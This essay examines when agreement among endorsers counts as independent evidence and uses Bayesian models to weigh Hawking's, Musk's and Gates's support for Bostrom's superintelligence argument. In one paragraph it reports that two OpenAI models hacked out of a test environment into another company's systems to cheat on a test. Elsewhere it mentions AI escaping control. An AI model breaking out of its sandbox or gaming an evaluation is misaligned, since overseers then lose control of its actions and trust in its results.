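*Belief Dependence* (Barnett, 2019) quotes Adam Elga and Thomas Kelly, who take opposite sides on whether to change one's mind when an equally good thinker disagrees. Both hold that extra opinions count only if they are independent, so copied opinions add nothing. Elga called the point "completely uncontroversial", though it later became controversial.

David Coady (not C. A. J. Coady, who defined testimony by the speaker's competence) objected in 2006 that followers may know whom to follow. Alves and Posselt explain the objection with a weather forecast in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a Portuguese-language survey of the debate. A forecaster in Porto Alegre predicts a cold day, and several sensible people who know his record believe him and repeat the prediction. They know nothing about meteorology and would repeat any forecast he made,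 right or wrong. But they may be good judges of meteorologists, and if so, their trust in him is a reason to trust him too.

A numerical example shows why Coady is right about the forecaster. Suppose the insurer thinks Ana's eyesight is equally likely to be sharp or poor. With sharp eyes, she would report a red light 90 percent of the time if the van ran it and 10 percent if it didn't. With poor eyes, she would report it half the time either way. Overall, the probability that she reports it is 70 percent if the van ran the light and 30 percent if it didn't, a ratio of about 2.3. Now Ben, an old friend who knows how well she sees, repeats her story, which he would do if her eyesight was sharp but not if it was poor. The probability of hearing the story from both of them is 45 percent if it is true and 5 percent if it is false. The ratio rises to 9, although Ben wasn't at the crossroads and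 never considered whether the story was plausible.

Coady takes cases like this to refute Goldman's principle. They do refute the slogan that followers never count, but Goldman's formula still holds. For the insurer, Ben is not a non-discriminating reflector, because Ana is more likely to have poor eyesight if her report is false, and Ben would have kept quiet if she did. Ben's agreement stops adding evidence once the insurer has an optician's report on Ana. Musk's tweet could have added evidence in the same way for people who had never heard of Bostrom, by suggesting that Bostrom was not a crank. It could do much less for readers who had already looked up Bostrom's post at Oxford and his publications.

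Jennifer Lackey went further in 2013. She argued that even a belief that rests completely on someone else's word usually adds support, and she distinguished two ways of relying on a source. In autonomous dependence, a person considers whether the source is reliable, watches for evidence against what it says, and compares it with what he already believes. In non-autonomous dependence, he accepts it without these checks, as a very young child believes its parents. Alves and Posselt illustrate the autonomous kind with three food analysts who disagree over whether a pizza contained gluten. Catarina and Daniel tested the same sample, and she says it did while he says it didn't. Abigail tested nothing but sides with Catarina, whom she knows and trusts. On Lackey's view, Abigail's opinion has some weight of its own, because she would have questioned Catarina's finding if it had conflicted with what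 she knows about testing food.

Lackey agrees that someone who would repeat anything he hears adds no evidence, but she denies that his dependence on others is the reason. She is asking how to respond to disagreement among epistemic peers, people with the same evidence and equal ability to assess it. In her view, such a person isn't a peer because he isn't reasoning, and his opinion would be worthless whomever he got it from.

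Barnett answers that Lackey is right to exclude the parrot if peers are people who are equally likely to reason well. But if peers are people who are equally likely to be correct, then someone who parrots an excellent logician is her peer, because he gets exactly the same answers right. His agreement still adds no evidence, and only his dependence on her can explain why.

Lackey's distinction has another problem when applied to celebrities. Almost all adults who recommend a serious book have considered whether its author is reliable and whether its claims fit with their own knowledge. Autonomy describes how a person formed an opinion, and a conscientious person can do all the checking without ever catching a mistake.

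### Copying in a logic exam

Barnett proposes asking whether an outsider could have predicted the agreement. One person's belief depends completely on another's if an outsider who knew the second person's belief, but not what the first had concluded, would be rational to be certain of the first person's belief. The outsider then learns nothing new from finding that the two agree.

His most striking example involves no copying. In it, millions of people judge the sex of chickens by how they strut, a method that is right 90 percent of the time and that they never misapply. If they all declare a passing chicken male, a bystander should be 90 percent confident that it is, just as he should have been after hearing from one of them. They may have discovered the method separately and never met, but because they use the same method, they were bound to give the same answer. If one woman who uses an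 equally reliable method based on head movements then says the chicken is female, the bystander should consider male and female equally likely.

The same thing can happen with an argument about AI. Several people may each reason that humans rule the other animals because humans are cleverer, and that cleverer machines would therefore rule humans. They are all using the same method, so if it misleads one of them, it misleads them all, even if none of them has read Bostrom.

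Barnett's other cases take place during a logic exam, where Chad sits near Beth and each question has two possible answers. If Chad copies Beth blindly, an outsider who has seen her answers can predict his, and his add no evidence to hers.

Chad may also copy Beth's answer and then double-check it. This seems to be the sort of autonomy Lackey had in mind, but Barnett distinguishes two cases. If we know that Chad never changes an answer when he double-checks, he was bound to agree, and his agreement adds no more evidence than if he had copied without checking. If he has a 50 percent chance of finding and correcting a mistake, he might have disagreed, so his agreement adds some evidence.

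In another case, Chad doesn't look at the problem, but finds out how good Beth is at logic and copies her answer only if he is satisfied. An outsider who doesn't know what Chad concluded about Beth can learn it from seeing their answers match, which gives him more reason to trust her. The match adds nothing if he already knew that Chad thought well of her, because Chad's opinion is the evidence and would be worth just as much if he had missed the exam. The forecaster's followers in Coady's example fit this pattern. They add only their verdict on the forecaster, which should be counted once, however many of his forecasts they repeat.

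Noisy copying is copying with random errors. Suppose Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless he gets a six, in which case he writes the opposite. Nobody can predict his answer with certainty from hers, and he is right more often than not. But his answer adds no evidence for anyone who has seen Beth's, because the only new information in it is how the die fell.

Suppose that Beth is right five times out of six. Arithmetic on these set-ups then gives the chance that an answer is right when she and Chad agree on it:

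| How Chad arrives at his answer | Chance that the shared answer is right |
|---|---|
| Always copies Beth | 83% |
| Copies Beth, but reverses her answer on a six | 83% |
| Copies Beth, but corrects half of her mistakes | 91% |
| Works alone and is as good as Beth | 96% |
| Is as good as Beth and never wrong on the same question | 100% |

The 91 percent comes from imagining twelve questions, of which Beth gets ten right. If Chad corrects one of her two mistakes and never changes a correct answer, they agree on eleven answers, ten of which are right. As common sense would suggest, agreement from a careful reader of somebody else's work adds more evidence than a copyist's but less than an independent worker's.

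In the last row, Chad's agreement is stronger evidence than when he works alone, although he is no better at logic. Barnett imagines two students with strengths in different areas, so they rarely or never make the same mistake. They also agree less often than independent students would.

Noisy copying creates a problem for Barnett's emphasis on prediction. Agreement that is certain in advance adds no evidence, and uncertain agreement was supposed to add some, but Chad's agreement was uncertain and still adds none. Barnett correctly explains that Chad's answer combines a source we already know with one that has no bearing on the question. Goldman's formula gives the same result without a special explanation: Chad agrees with Beth five times in six whether she is right or wrong, so his factor is 1.

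An opinion can also depend on several people at once. In another of Barnett's examples, Dawn asks three friends who have worked separately and adopts the answer that most of them favour. No single friend's answer would let us predict hers, and she may well be more reliable than any of them. But someone who has already heard from all three learns nothing from Dawn. Hawking likewise drew on more than one earlier writer. If he only passed on what Good and Omohundro had argued, his warning doesn't count as a third piece of evidence alongside theirs.

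### Experts who make up their own minds

A related dispute is whether agreement among experts is more trustworthy if each has made up their own mind. Dellsén tried to prove that it is in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* (2020).

Dellsén calls an expert autonomous when other experts' acceptance of a claim does not directly influence whether she accepts it. They may still influence her indirectly, by giving her an argument that she weighs for herself. His model is a doctor giving a second opinion. The patient wants her to set aside the first doctor's diagnosis and judge from the symptoms and test results, even if her colleague's view affects what she privately believes. Dellsén concedes that autonomy doesn't make her more accurate, since she might do just as well by trusting an equally good colleague. It benefits the people who consult both of them. He compares this benefit to what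 the nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell called consilience, the extra support a theory gets when unrelated kinds of evidence point to it.

The proof compares two groups, one more autonomous than the other, and begins with Bayes' rule:

P(H | all accept H) = P(H) × P(all accept H | H true) / P(all accept H)

Dellsén assumes that each expert in one group has a counterpart in the other who is just as likely to accept H. Members of the less autonomous group influence each other more, so they are more likely to be unanimous, and P(all accept H) is higher for them. He also assumes that the two groups are equally likely to agree on H if H is true. The numerator in Bayes' theorem is then the same for both groups, but the denominator is larger for the less autonomous group, so its agreement is weaker evidence for H.

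The algebra is correct, but Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, traces the problem to the assumption about true hypotheses. The less autonomous group agrees more often overall, so if it agrees no more often on truths, all of its extra agreement must be on falsehoods. Dellsén introduced the assumption to make the comparison fair, but it determines the result.

In an example with a hundred hypotheses, half of them true, two experts each accept 40 of the true ones and 20 of the false ones. If their opinions are conditionally independent, they will both accept about 32 truths and 8 falsehoods, so 80 percent of the hypotheses they both accept are true. Two other experts, individually just as accurate, influence each other and both accept 46 hypotheses instead of 40. On Dellsén's assumption, 32 of these are true, as before, and 14 are false, so the share of truths falls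 to about 70 percent. But we could just as well assume that the number of falsehoods stays at 8. Then 38 of the 46 are true, or about 83 percent, which is higher than for the independent pair.

Dellsén told Wright that the comparison applies only to groups that have already agreed, so how easily they reached agreement doesn't matter. Wright replied that the assumption still makes the dependent group less reliable in those cases, and that the opposite assumption still reverses the result. Wright's reply seems correct, because how often a group agrees cannot by itself show how often it agrees on the truth.

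Influence can also plausibly lead people towards the truth. Wright imagines two experts, Iris and Jill, neither of whom can on her own rule out every alternative to H. Jill explains why one alternative fails, using facts that Iris already knew but had never put together. Both then accept H, each on her own judgment. Their opinions have become more dependent on each other and also more likely to be right. The example shows Goldman's second route to partial independence from the experts' point of view.

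Wright still thinks that autonomy is valuable, for a reason that isn't in any formula. If Iris accepts H merely because Jill does, nobody uses Iris's knowledge to look for faults in it. A group that examines a claim from a wider range of critical viewpoints is less likely to accept it in error, a mechanism he calls critical triangulation. The experts must therefore also differ from one another. Ten identical experts who each decide alone are like one expert who checks the same evidence ten times. Wright would expect three economists from the US Federal Reserve to miss more about a policy's long-term effect on unemployment than a group made up of one Federal Reserve economist, one experimental economist and one sociologist.

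Wright is modest about how much this proves. A varied group will agree on fewer falsehoods, but it will also agree less often on anything, so its agreement is a better sign of truth only if variety reduces false agreement by a larger proportion than it reduces agreement overall. Wright thinks this will usually hold for real experts, though he admits that it may be hard to tell which of two groups has the wider range of viewpoints. Even so, his mechanism explains the last row of the exam table, because two people who make different mistakes can catch each other's.

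*Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement* (2022) uses jury theorems, mathematical results about how often majorities are right, to estimate how much dependence among a group's members reduces the majority's reliability. If the dependence is moderate, even the lowest possible competence of the majority is above that of its average member. We can't assume this result applies to Hawking, Musk and Gates, because whether their dependence on earlier writers was moderate is in dispute.

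### Would he have turned it down?

Barnett's last example comes closest to the case of Bostrom and his admirers. Beth thinks up an argument that convinces Chad. Another student disagrees with them and has her own argument, which she has not yet tried on anyone. To judge how much evidence Chad's agreement adds, Barnett sets aside the fact that he agreed and estimates how likely Beth's argument was to persuade him if it was good, and how likely if it was bad. Chad adds almost nothing if Beth is so charismatic that she would have persuaded him either way. But if he could well have disagreed, their shared view deserves more confidence than the other student's.

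In practice, the question to ask about an endorser is whether they would have declined to endorse the argument if it had been bad. Goldman's second route, Barnett's double-checking and Wright's critical viewpoints all lead to this question. Lackey's autonomous believer also passes this test, provided that his checking could have changed his mind.

Asking whether someone would have declined a bad argument covers only half of the comparison. A sceptic who turns down nearly everything would have declined a good argument as well, so his rare praise may be weak evidence. Rare praise can also be strong evidence, because someone who endorses one good argument in ten and one bad argument in a hundred rarely endorses anything, yet his endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 10. Declining also includes saying nothing, since a famous reader who finds a book unconvincing will usually put it down without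 telling anyone.

A bad argument can have a true conclusion, so an endorser who would have caught a bad argument vouches for the reasoning, and for the conclusion only as far as the reasoning supports it. Barnett also warns that it may be impossible to settle how reliable anyone is on subjects such as politics, philosophy and religion. The long-term future of AI is more like those subjects than like a logic exam, where the answers can be checked.

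If Musk has already endorsed an argument, Gates's endorsement adds evidence only if Gates would have withheld it over a flaw that Musk had missed. Each later endorsement adds evidence only if the endorser could have caught a flaw that everyone before had missed. If a hundred endorsers would all overlook the same kind of flaw, their agreement is no evidence that the argument is free of it.

To apply the test to Hawking, Musk and Gates, a reader needs to know which version of the argument each man had seen, whether he understood the subject well enough to see where the argument might fail, and whether he would have been willing to say so. Hawking's post as an adviser to CSER and Musk's at FLI would have made a public change of mind awkward for both. The most useful evidence would be a case where one of them examined a similar warning and rejected it. The closest recorded case is Musk's hesitation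 over funding FLI, which concerned only the remedy. Their agreement is also stronger evidence if a physicist, an engineer and a programmer would each have spotted a different sort of mistake than if all three would have missed the same one.

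## What the three could judge for themselves

Goldman asks readers to imagine sitting in a parked car with their eyes closed while someone nearby calls out the make and colour of each passing car. He writes that they would have some reason to believe the speaker until they opened their eyes and saw that he was blindfolded. They could notice the blindfold without knowing anything about cars. Likewise, readers who can't assess an argument about AI can ask what each of its endorsers was in a position to know.

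Bostrom's conclusion depends on five claims, and a person may know a great deal about one and nothing about another. The claims are that physics allows machines more intelligent than people, that somebody may build one before very long, that it would soon far surpass human intelligence, that its goals would probably conflict with human welfare, and that people could not then correct it or switch it off.

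### Physics, pace and software

Hawking could judge the claim about physics as well as anyone. The claim isn't quite trivial, since Roger Penrose, who worked with him on black holes, has long argued that the brain relies on physics no computer can reproduce. Hawking disagreed with him in print in 1997, long before CSER existed, so his testimony on this point was independent. Unfortunately, it is also the least disputed claim. If a reader was already 95 percent sure of it and Hawking makes her 99 percent sure, her confidence in a conclusion that depends on it rises only from 10 percent to about 10.4 percent. Hawking could not learn from studying black holes how fast AI research was moving, and when a Reddit user asked what goals a machine would have, he cited Omohundro.

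Musk said he knew how fast AI was moving. He had invested in two AI companies, one of which, Vicarious, hoped to build a single design that would match people at vision, language and movement, according to IBTimes UK. In November 2014 a comment by Musk appeared on Edge, a website where scientists and writers debate, below a conversation with the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. He wrote that progress was "close to exponential" and that people without "direct exposure to groups like Deepmind" had no idea how fast it was. He saw a risk of "something seriously dangerous" happening within five years, or ten at most, and said he was not crying wolf about something he didn't understand.

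The comment soon disappeared from the site, and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years* took the full text from a Reddit user's copy. The copies differ slightly. SlashGear's *Elon Musk's Private Warning On AI* has "artificial general intelligence" in the first line where others have only "artificial intelligence". But Musk's spokespeople confirmed that he wrote the comment, and said he had meant to email it privately to Edge's founder, John Brockman. It is therefore good evidence of what Musk believed, and perhaps better than the tweet, because he didn't intend it for the public.

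Musk's experience as an investor is weaker evidence about AI. In the longer text that Business Insider printed, he wrote that the leading AI companies recognised the danger but believed they could control digital superintelligences and stop bad ones from escaping onto the internet. He was still repeating other people's views, but these came from the people building AI, so they add something for a reader who has counted only Bostrom as a source. But an investor mostly sees demonstrations and hears from founders, who like to tell investors that progress is fast.

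Musk's forecast can also be compared with events, and he seems to have known something about the pace of AI progress. His ten years ran out in November 2024 without an obvious disaster. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had hacked their way out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to cheat on the test (Pringle, 2026, *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks*). If that counts as "seriously dangerous", Musk was wrong by less than two years, far less than anyone who had expected nothing of the kind before 2060.

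Gates knew what computers do better than brains, and at the Boao Forum he used that knowledge to explain how a machine could overtake people almost at once. Having sold operating systems, he must also have known that large programs contain mistakes their developers find only after release. That bears on whether people could keep control of a superintelligence, though he didn't bring it up at Boao. His record on judging the pace of AI progress is poor. When Microsoft was about to invest $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, Gates opposed the investment and told Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, "You're going to burn this billion dollars", according to Windows Central.

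So Musk expected too much too soon and Gates too little. This helps the case that they were thinking for themselves, since two people who took their view of AI's pace from the same source would tend to be wrong in the same direction. As in Barnett's logic exam, agreement between people who make different mistakes is stronger evidence. But this supports only their view of the pace, and a reader can accept that AI was advancing quickly without believing that it would turn against people.

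### The co-author who worked on AI

Four people wrote the 2014 article, and only Stuart Russell worked on AI. Readers noticed this at the time on LessWrong, an online forum founded by Yudkowsky where people had worried about superintelligence for years. One called the article "a big deal" and was startled to see Russell's name on it. This reader gave little weight to the physicists, "who are well outside their area of expertise", but considered Russell respectable and the subject "exactly his nominal area". The reader had met Russell a few times as a student and remembered him as thoughtful and not given to pet theories.

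Others were less impressed. One found the article "pretty lacking in actual argument" and doubted that it would have persuaded anyone who wasn't already concerned, but thought its authors' standing made it somewhat significant. Another replied that it was simply an argument from authority, and asked what else six paragraphs in the Huffington Post could be. A third pointed out that all the authors were on the advisory board of the new organisation behind it. It is telling that these people discounted Hawking, since they had good reason to welcome him as an ally.

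Russell had not discovered the danger independently either. The standard AI textbook that he wrote with Peter Norvig, later a research director at Google, mentions Yudkowsky and his idea of "Friendly AI", so Russell had known the argument for years before he signed. But he had the training to reject it if he found it wrong. Norvig knew the same literature, and one LessWrong reader regretted that he seemed "lukewarm to the cause". If that is right, an expert who understood the argument could decline to support it, which makes Russell's support more informative.

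Russell could also give a reason from his own field. In a comment on Lanier's conversation at Edge, he observed that a system told to optimise a few quantities will often push the quantities left out of its instructions to extremes. AI researchers can watch this happen in small programs. Russell could only guess whether it would also happen in a machine far cleverer than its designers, but he based his guess on something he had seen.

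The table gives a rough judgment of who could check each claim from his own knowledge in 2014 and 2015.

| Claim | Hawking | Musk | Gates | Russell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics allows machines cleverer than people | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Somebody may build one before long | No | Partly, as an investor | Partly, with a poor record | As well as anyone |
| It would soon leave people far behind | No | No | Partly | Partly |
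| Its goals would probably clash with human welfare | No | No | No | Partly |
| People could not correct it or switch it off | No | No | Barely | Partly |

The three famous men had almost nothing of their own to contribute on the last two claims, which are the ones that make the argument frightening.

### Experts outside their fields

Hawking may have been what the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne, in *Epistemic Trespassing* (2018), calls an epistemic trespasser, someone competent in one field who passes judgment in another where he lacks competence. Ballantyne's leading example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace, then told the public that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. When medical researchers found no such effect, Pauling accused them of fraud. Vitamin C manufacturers helped pay for his campaign.

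Ballantyne thinks that an expert needs both enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions reliably and enough skill to interpret that evidence. Some questions, which he calls hybridized questions, need evidence or skills from more than one field. For example, palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography are all relevant to what killed the dinosaurs. Someone who answers that question from one of these fields, knowing that the others are relevant, has a reason to be less confident. Ballantyne calls this reason higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how well someone has judged the evidence rather than about the dinosaurs.

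He considers three excuses a trespasser might offer. The first is that the other field has nothing relevant to contribute, as a sceptic would say of astrology. The second is that the trespasser's own evidence settles the matter, though it is then hard to see why the debate goes on. The third is that the trespasser's skills carry over, which is what people usually mean when they say that Hawking was a genius.

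Psychologists have studied how well skills carry over from one task to another. In an experiment from 1908, repeated in Cincinnati in 1941, schoolboys shot at an underwater target. Those who had first learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the target's depth. The two tasks were very similar, and skills carry over less well when tasks differ more. Children in Brazil who did sums easily while selling peanuts in the street failed at similar sums on paper. Another study tested historians and school students on documents from the American Revolution. The specialists in American history did best, but the other historians still beat the students, so some skill does carry over to neighbouring subjects. Ballantyne compares a trespasser to a classical pianist who says he can play bebop. The pianist might be right, but people will want to hear him play. In 2014,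 none of the three men had any record of sound judgment about the goals of machines.

Ballantyne advises trespassers either to learn the other field or to retreat to the part of the question that belongs to their own. Hawking's statement that no physical law stands in the way falls within his field, but his prediction that AI might end the human race does not. Ballantyne also allows an "easement", under which a trespasser's view becomes more reasonable if a colleague from the other field tests it and finds it sound. Hawking had such a colleague in Russell, which defends him against the charge of irresponsibility. But if his confidence about AI was reasonable because Russell had approved of it, a listener who has already taken Russell's view into account gains little from Hawking's.

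Critics reply that Ballantyne draws the boundaries too confidently. *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, an essay on the blog Noahpinion, asks who gets to assign intellectual territory to a group of experts, and complains that Ballantyne neglects the good outsiders can do. Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that trespassers can defend themselves more often than philosophers have recognised, provided they know when to defer and to whom.

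The long-term future of AI is a good example for these critics. Most AI researchers in 2014 worked on narrow tasks, and no one had observed a superintelligence. By Ballantyne's own definition, there may have been no experts on a superintelligence's goals, in which case Hawking wasn't trespassing on anyone's field and was as entitled to an opinion as anyone else. But the absence of experts is a reason to trust Bostrom and Russell less on this point, and it doesn't make Hawking's word more reliable.

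*Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (Satta, 2022) cites a guideline by the philosopher Mikkel Gerken that experts speaking outside their field should say so when listeners may mistake their words for expert testimony. Hawking came close to following this guideline when he warned Reddit users against anyone who claimed to know when human-level AI would arrive. Musk did the opposite when he gave an assurance that he understood the subject.

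Famous people have a further problem, because audiences nearly always hear them and often believe them. Philosophers call the ability to influence what others think, believe and know "epistemic power". Celebrities can have too much of it, either because people find them more credible than their knowledge warrants or because they get attention that better-informed people can't. Archer, Alfano and Dennis argue in *On the uses and abuses of celebrity epistemic power* that celebrities therefore have a duty not to direct people to untrustworthy sources, and a looser duty to pass attention on to those who deserve it.

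By that standard, Musk's tweet was a fairly good use of fame, since it sent people to a long book by a specialist. But Robert De Niro also directed attention to someone else's work when he recommended an anti-vaccination film on television in 2016. To direct attention well, a celebrity must be able to tell who deserves it, and that takes some of the competence in question.

### What Gates and Musk came to think

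Hawking died in 2018. The other two have had years in which to depart from Bostrom, and both have done so.

Gates first departed by sounding calmer. In an essay of March 2023 he named three books that had shaped his thinking: *Superintelligence*, Tegmark's *Life 3.0* and *A Thousand Brains* by Jeff Hawkins, an inventor and brain researcher who doubts that intelligent machines would threaten humanity. Gates wrote that he didn't agree with everything in them and that the authors "don't agree with each other either". He repeated his argument from Boao about a general learning algorithm, which he thought might be a decade or a century away. He wrote that an AI might run out of control, but that recent advances had not made this any more urgent. *What Bill Gates Thinks About the Risks From AI* (Henshall, 2023) reported that he added in July that the future of AI was "not as grim as some people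 think".

This is the best evidence that Gates could disagree with Musk and Bostrom. Musk was calling for a pause in AI development that year. Gates had said in 2015 that he agreed with Musk, but he looked at the same new systems and was not alarmed. A mere follower of either man would have been alarmed too. Gates's independence doesn't show that he was right, and he later said that he had underestimated the technology.

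In August 2026 Gates told *The New York Times* that AI had improved far beyond his expectations. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had shocked him. Coding is the subject he knows best, so he could check for himself how good these systems were, and he said they were now "in a meaningful sense better than I am", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. In 2015 he had not wanted to slow AI down. Now he wrote that he would probably support a credible plan to slow it globally, though he didn't expect one, as Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026) reported.

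Most of Gates's new warning, however, concerns dangers other than Bostrom's. The three main risks in Gates (2026), *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates*, are that jobs will vanish for good, that criminals and governments will be able to do more harm, and that AI will replace human relationships. A reader who counts both this essay and his 2015 endorsement as support for Bostrom's argument about superintelligence is therefore partly counting his views on unemployment.

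Gates did raise the loss of control in an interview with GeekWire, saying he had expected it to be a problem for "many years from now" but was no longer sure. His reason was a podcast in which Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, said that developers understand less and less of what goes on inside their systems, and that advanced models could end up working against them. Gates described such people as "super expert on the thing". He may well be right to defer to them, but even after eleven more years he was relaying someone else's view on the claim that matters most.

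Musk's conduct is harder to interpret. He helped found OpenAI in 2015, and in July 2023, months after calling for a pause, he launched his own company, xAI. Fortune (2023) noted that Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, was to advise it. An unthinking disciple of Bostrom would certainly not build the technology he feared. But Musk's decision to build it, like his hesitation over funding FLI, shows independence about the remedy, while he has continued to assert the danger in much the same terms.

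In October 2024, Musk also gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI "goes bad", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) in *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance*. He gave the same range for humanity's annihilation in an interview with *The Economist*, Fong reported in *Musk highlights existential threat amid headlong race for AI*. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, has given the same figure, and when Musk used it in March 2024, he said he probably agreed with Hinton. Hinton himself says that anybody who offers such estimates is "really just making a wild guess", as quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The two men's matching estimates may therefore amount to a single guess.

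Musk's positions on AI seemed inconsistent in the autumn of 2026. In September he backed a call by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to slow the most advanced AI development (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). In October he returned to his old image of humanity as a biological boot loader, which in 2014 he had hoped wasn't true. *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported that he now said spreading superintelligence beyond Earth could be a form of success, though he still expressed concern about safety. His prediction had hardly changed in twelve years, but he was much more cheerful about it and sounded closer to Larry Page, whose talk of machines as the next stage of evolution had once appalled him.

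### What each stood to gain

Musk owns a rocket company, SpaceX, which may partly explain his interest in sending superintelligence into space. The company also has an AI unit, which he plans to rename SpaceXSI (Constantin, 2026, *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump's AI order*). Interests like these affect how much weight a statement deserves, though they don't make it false.

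Suppose the cyclist's brother tells the insurer that the van ran the red light. He wants his brother to be paid, so he would say this 90 percent of the time if it was true and 60 percent of the time if it wasn't, which gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. Now suppose the van's owner says the same thing, although it will cost him money. He would admit it only 30 percent of the time if it was true and perhaps 1 percent of the time if it was false, so the ratio is about 30. The owner is much less likely to speak up, but his statement is much stronger evidence because he would so rarely make it if it was false.

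Musk's warnings since 2023 can't carry much weight, because his motives conflict and it is hard to say what he would have said if the danger were unreal. Like the owner's admission, the warnings seem to go against his interests, since he told the public that AI might go badly wrong while raising billions of dollars for xAI. But a founder who says that his product could end the world is also saying that it will be enormously powerful, which investors may like to hear. A general slowdown also suits any company that is behind its rivals. By November 2026 he had an interest on the other side as well. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* (2026) reported that he was mocking Anthropic's fears as that company agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month.

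Gates's statements are easier to interpret. He wrote his reassuring essays of 2023 while Microsoft had a $13 billion stake in OpenAI, as Pringle (2023) pointed out in *Bill Gates likens the rise of A.I. to nuclear weapons*, so they deserve somewhat less weight. In 2026 he was speaking against the industry that made him rich. He also reported what its leaders say in private, which he was well placed to know. By his account, they are very worried and tell one another to keep quiet because they are trying to raise the next trillion dollars. He told GeekWire that this was true of all the leaders he knew, "which is basically everybody but Elon". If he is right, their public optimism deserves little weight.

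Neither Hawking nor Gates had much to lose by warning about AI in 2014, and Musk didn't have a great deal to lose either. Russell had more to lose, because he had spent his career in AI and public alarm could have lost his colleagues money and goodwill. He was also an adviser to CSER, which gave him a smaller interest in warning the public. On balance, though, his warning went against his own interest, which makes it somewhat more credible.

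## Estimating how much an endorsement should move belief

What Hawking, Musk and Gates knew, whom they had learned from and what they stood to gain matter because they affect how likely each man was to endorse Bostrom's argument if it was a bad one. Nobody has measured that likelihood, so nobody can calculate how much their endorsements should move belief. A small model with illustrative inputs can still show how large the effect might be and which facts it depends on.

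### An endorser who looks for flaws

Suppose a reader hasn't studied Bostrom's argument and thinks it equally likely to be sound or flawed. "Flawed" means that it contains a mistake that keeps it from supporting its conclusion. A minor error, such as a wrong date, wouldn't count. She then hears that a famous person has endorsed the argument.

Suppose he is an imperfect checker. He examined the argument first, and if it had a decisive flaw, he had a probability d of finding it. If he finds a flaw, he stays silent, and if he finds none, he endorses the argument. He therefore endorses every sound argument, and he endorses a flawed one with probability 1 − d. The likelihood ratio of his endorsement is:

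1 / (1 − d)

Suppose an endorser reviews 1,000 arguments, of which 500 are sound and 500 are flawed. If he catches 20 percent of the flawed ones (d = 0.2), he endorses all 500 sound arguments and 400 flawed ones. About 56 percent of the arguments he endorses are therefore sound, so his endorsement should raise a reader's belief that an argument is sound from 50 percent to about 56 percent.

| Chance of catching a decisive flaw (d) | Likelihood ratio | Reader's belief, starting from 50% |
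|---|---|---|
| 0 (a pure relay) | 1 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 91% |

An endorsement moves a more sceptical reader less. If she gives the argument a 10 percent chance of being sound, an endorser with d = 0.2 raises that to about 12 percent.

The number d has to reflect both an endorser's ability to find a flaw and his willingness to hold back if he does. Suppose he would find half of all decisive flaws, but he advises an institute that promotes the argument, and half the time he found a flaw he would endorse the argument anyway. Then d is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the ratio falls from 2 to 1.33. Hawking held such a role, as an adviser to CSER, when he wrote about AI, though nobody knows how much it swayed him.

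A realistic d is hard to estimate, but even trained checkers miss many errors. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), a paper on how to treat expert estimates of catastrophic risk, cites a sample of articles from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11 percent of the statistical results contained errors, most of them in rounding or copying. Authors and editors missed these errors despite having every reason to look for them, and a slip in arithmetic is much easier to recognise than a mistake about how a future machine would behave. The figure doesn't give us d, however, because we don't know how many other errors the journals caught before publication.

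### Three endorsers with the same blind spot

If three people endorse the argument, each with d = 0.2, and one person's chance of catching a flaw doesn't depend on whether the others catch it (conditional independence), all three miss it with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. The likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.512, or about 1.95, which is 1.25 cubed. The reader should go from 50 percent to about 66 percent. Ten such endorsers would take her to 90 percent, and more could bring her arbitrarily close to certainty.

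Some flaws are hard to see for a reason that affects everyone who looks. Ord and colleagues cite a simple search routine in Java's standard library that was widely used for nine years before anyone found a bug, which appeared only when the routine searched very large lists. Any number of programmers could have tried it on short lists and honestly reported that it worked.

A shared blind spot is easy to add to the model. Suppose that 70 percent of the decisive flaws the argument might have are of a kind that none of the three endorsers would notice. Each catches two thirds of the remaining 30 percent, so each still has d = 0.2, and any one of them alone is worth exactly what he was worth before. But the probability that all three miss a flaw is now:

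0.7 + 0.3 × (1/3)³ = 0.711

The ratio is 1 / 0.711, or about 1.41, and the reader's belief reaches only 58 percent. Of the 500 flawed arguments, 350 have their flaw in the blind spot. The first endorser catches 100 of the other 150, the second about 33 of the remaining 50, and the third about 11. That leaves about 6 for anyone else with the same blind spot to catch. The 350 remain however many such people endorse the argument, so the ratio can never exceed 1 / 0.7, or about 1.43.

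| Number of endorsers, each with d = 0.2 | Belief if their chances are separate | Belief if they share the blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| 2 | 61.0% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 66.1% | 58.4% |
| 10 | 90.3% | 58.8% |
| No limit | Approaches 100% | Approaches 58.8% |

Hawking, Musk and Gates plausibly had this kind of blind spot, since none of them had much firsthand knowledge of a machine's likely goals or how to control it.

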